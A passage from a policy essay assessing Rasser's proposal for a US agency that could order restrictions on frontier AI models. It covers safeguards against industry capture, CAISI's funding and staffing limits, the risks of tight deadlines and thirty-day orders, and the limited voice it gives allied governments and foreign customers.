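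Rasser expects critics to say that the industry would capture such an agency. He answers that the June order was itself a case of capture, because a company's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted it and nobody outside the government checked the company's claim. This shows that the existing system is bad, but the agency would still need protection from capture. His proposals include fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public money instead of industry fees, competing outside evaluators, and an expiry date after which Congress would have to renew the agency.

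Money may be a greater difficulty. CAISI, on which Rasser would build, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related weakness in a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI. Developers could release a model if the testers missed their deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the testers' capacity. Rasser's deadlines carry the same risk, because an understaffed agency could let a justified order lapse by failing to finish its report. Congress could allow one short extension with a judge's approval, which would be safer than letting the agency extend its own order.

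Thirty days is about a quarter of the model's four-month window. That is enough time to repair many safeguards, and a mistaken order that lasts only a month does limited damage. For that first month, this arrangement is better than the other three because only it combines speed with power over the developer. It also answers much of Pettit's complaint by making the power harder to use at will.

Rasser's proposal does less for people outside the United States. He wants allies to recognise American safety reviews, then adopt common tests and eventually align their export controls. He argues that most allies lack the access, computing power and staff with security clearances to review leading models themselves. Recognition would spare their companies repeated tests, but it would not give their governments a vote on whether to cut off access to a model. He also doesn't propose a hearing for foreign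 customers.

Congress could give foreign customers the right to challenge an order in an American court and require an allied group to agree to any extension beyond thirty days. A later Congress could repeal these protections, so a government that needs a model to defend its power stations would still want one it can run itself.
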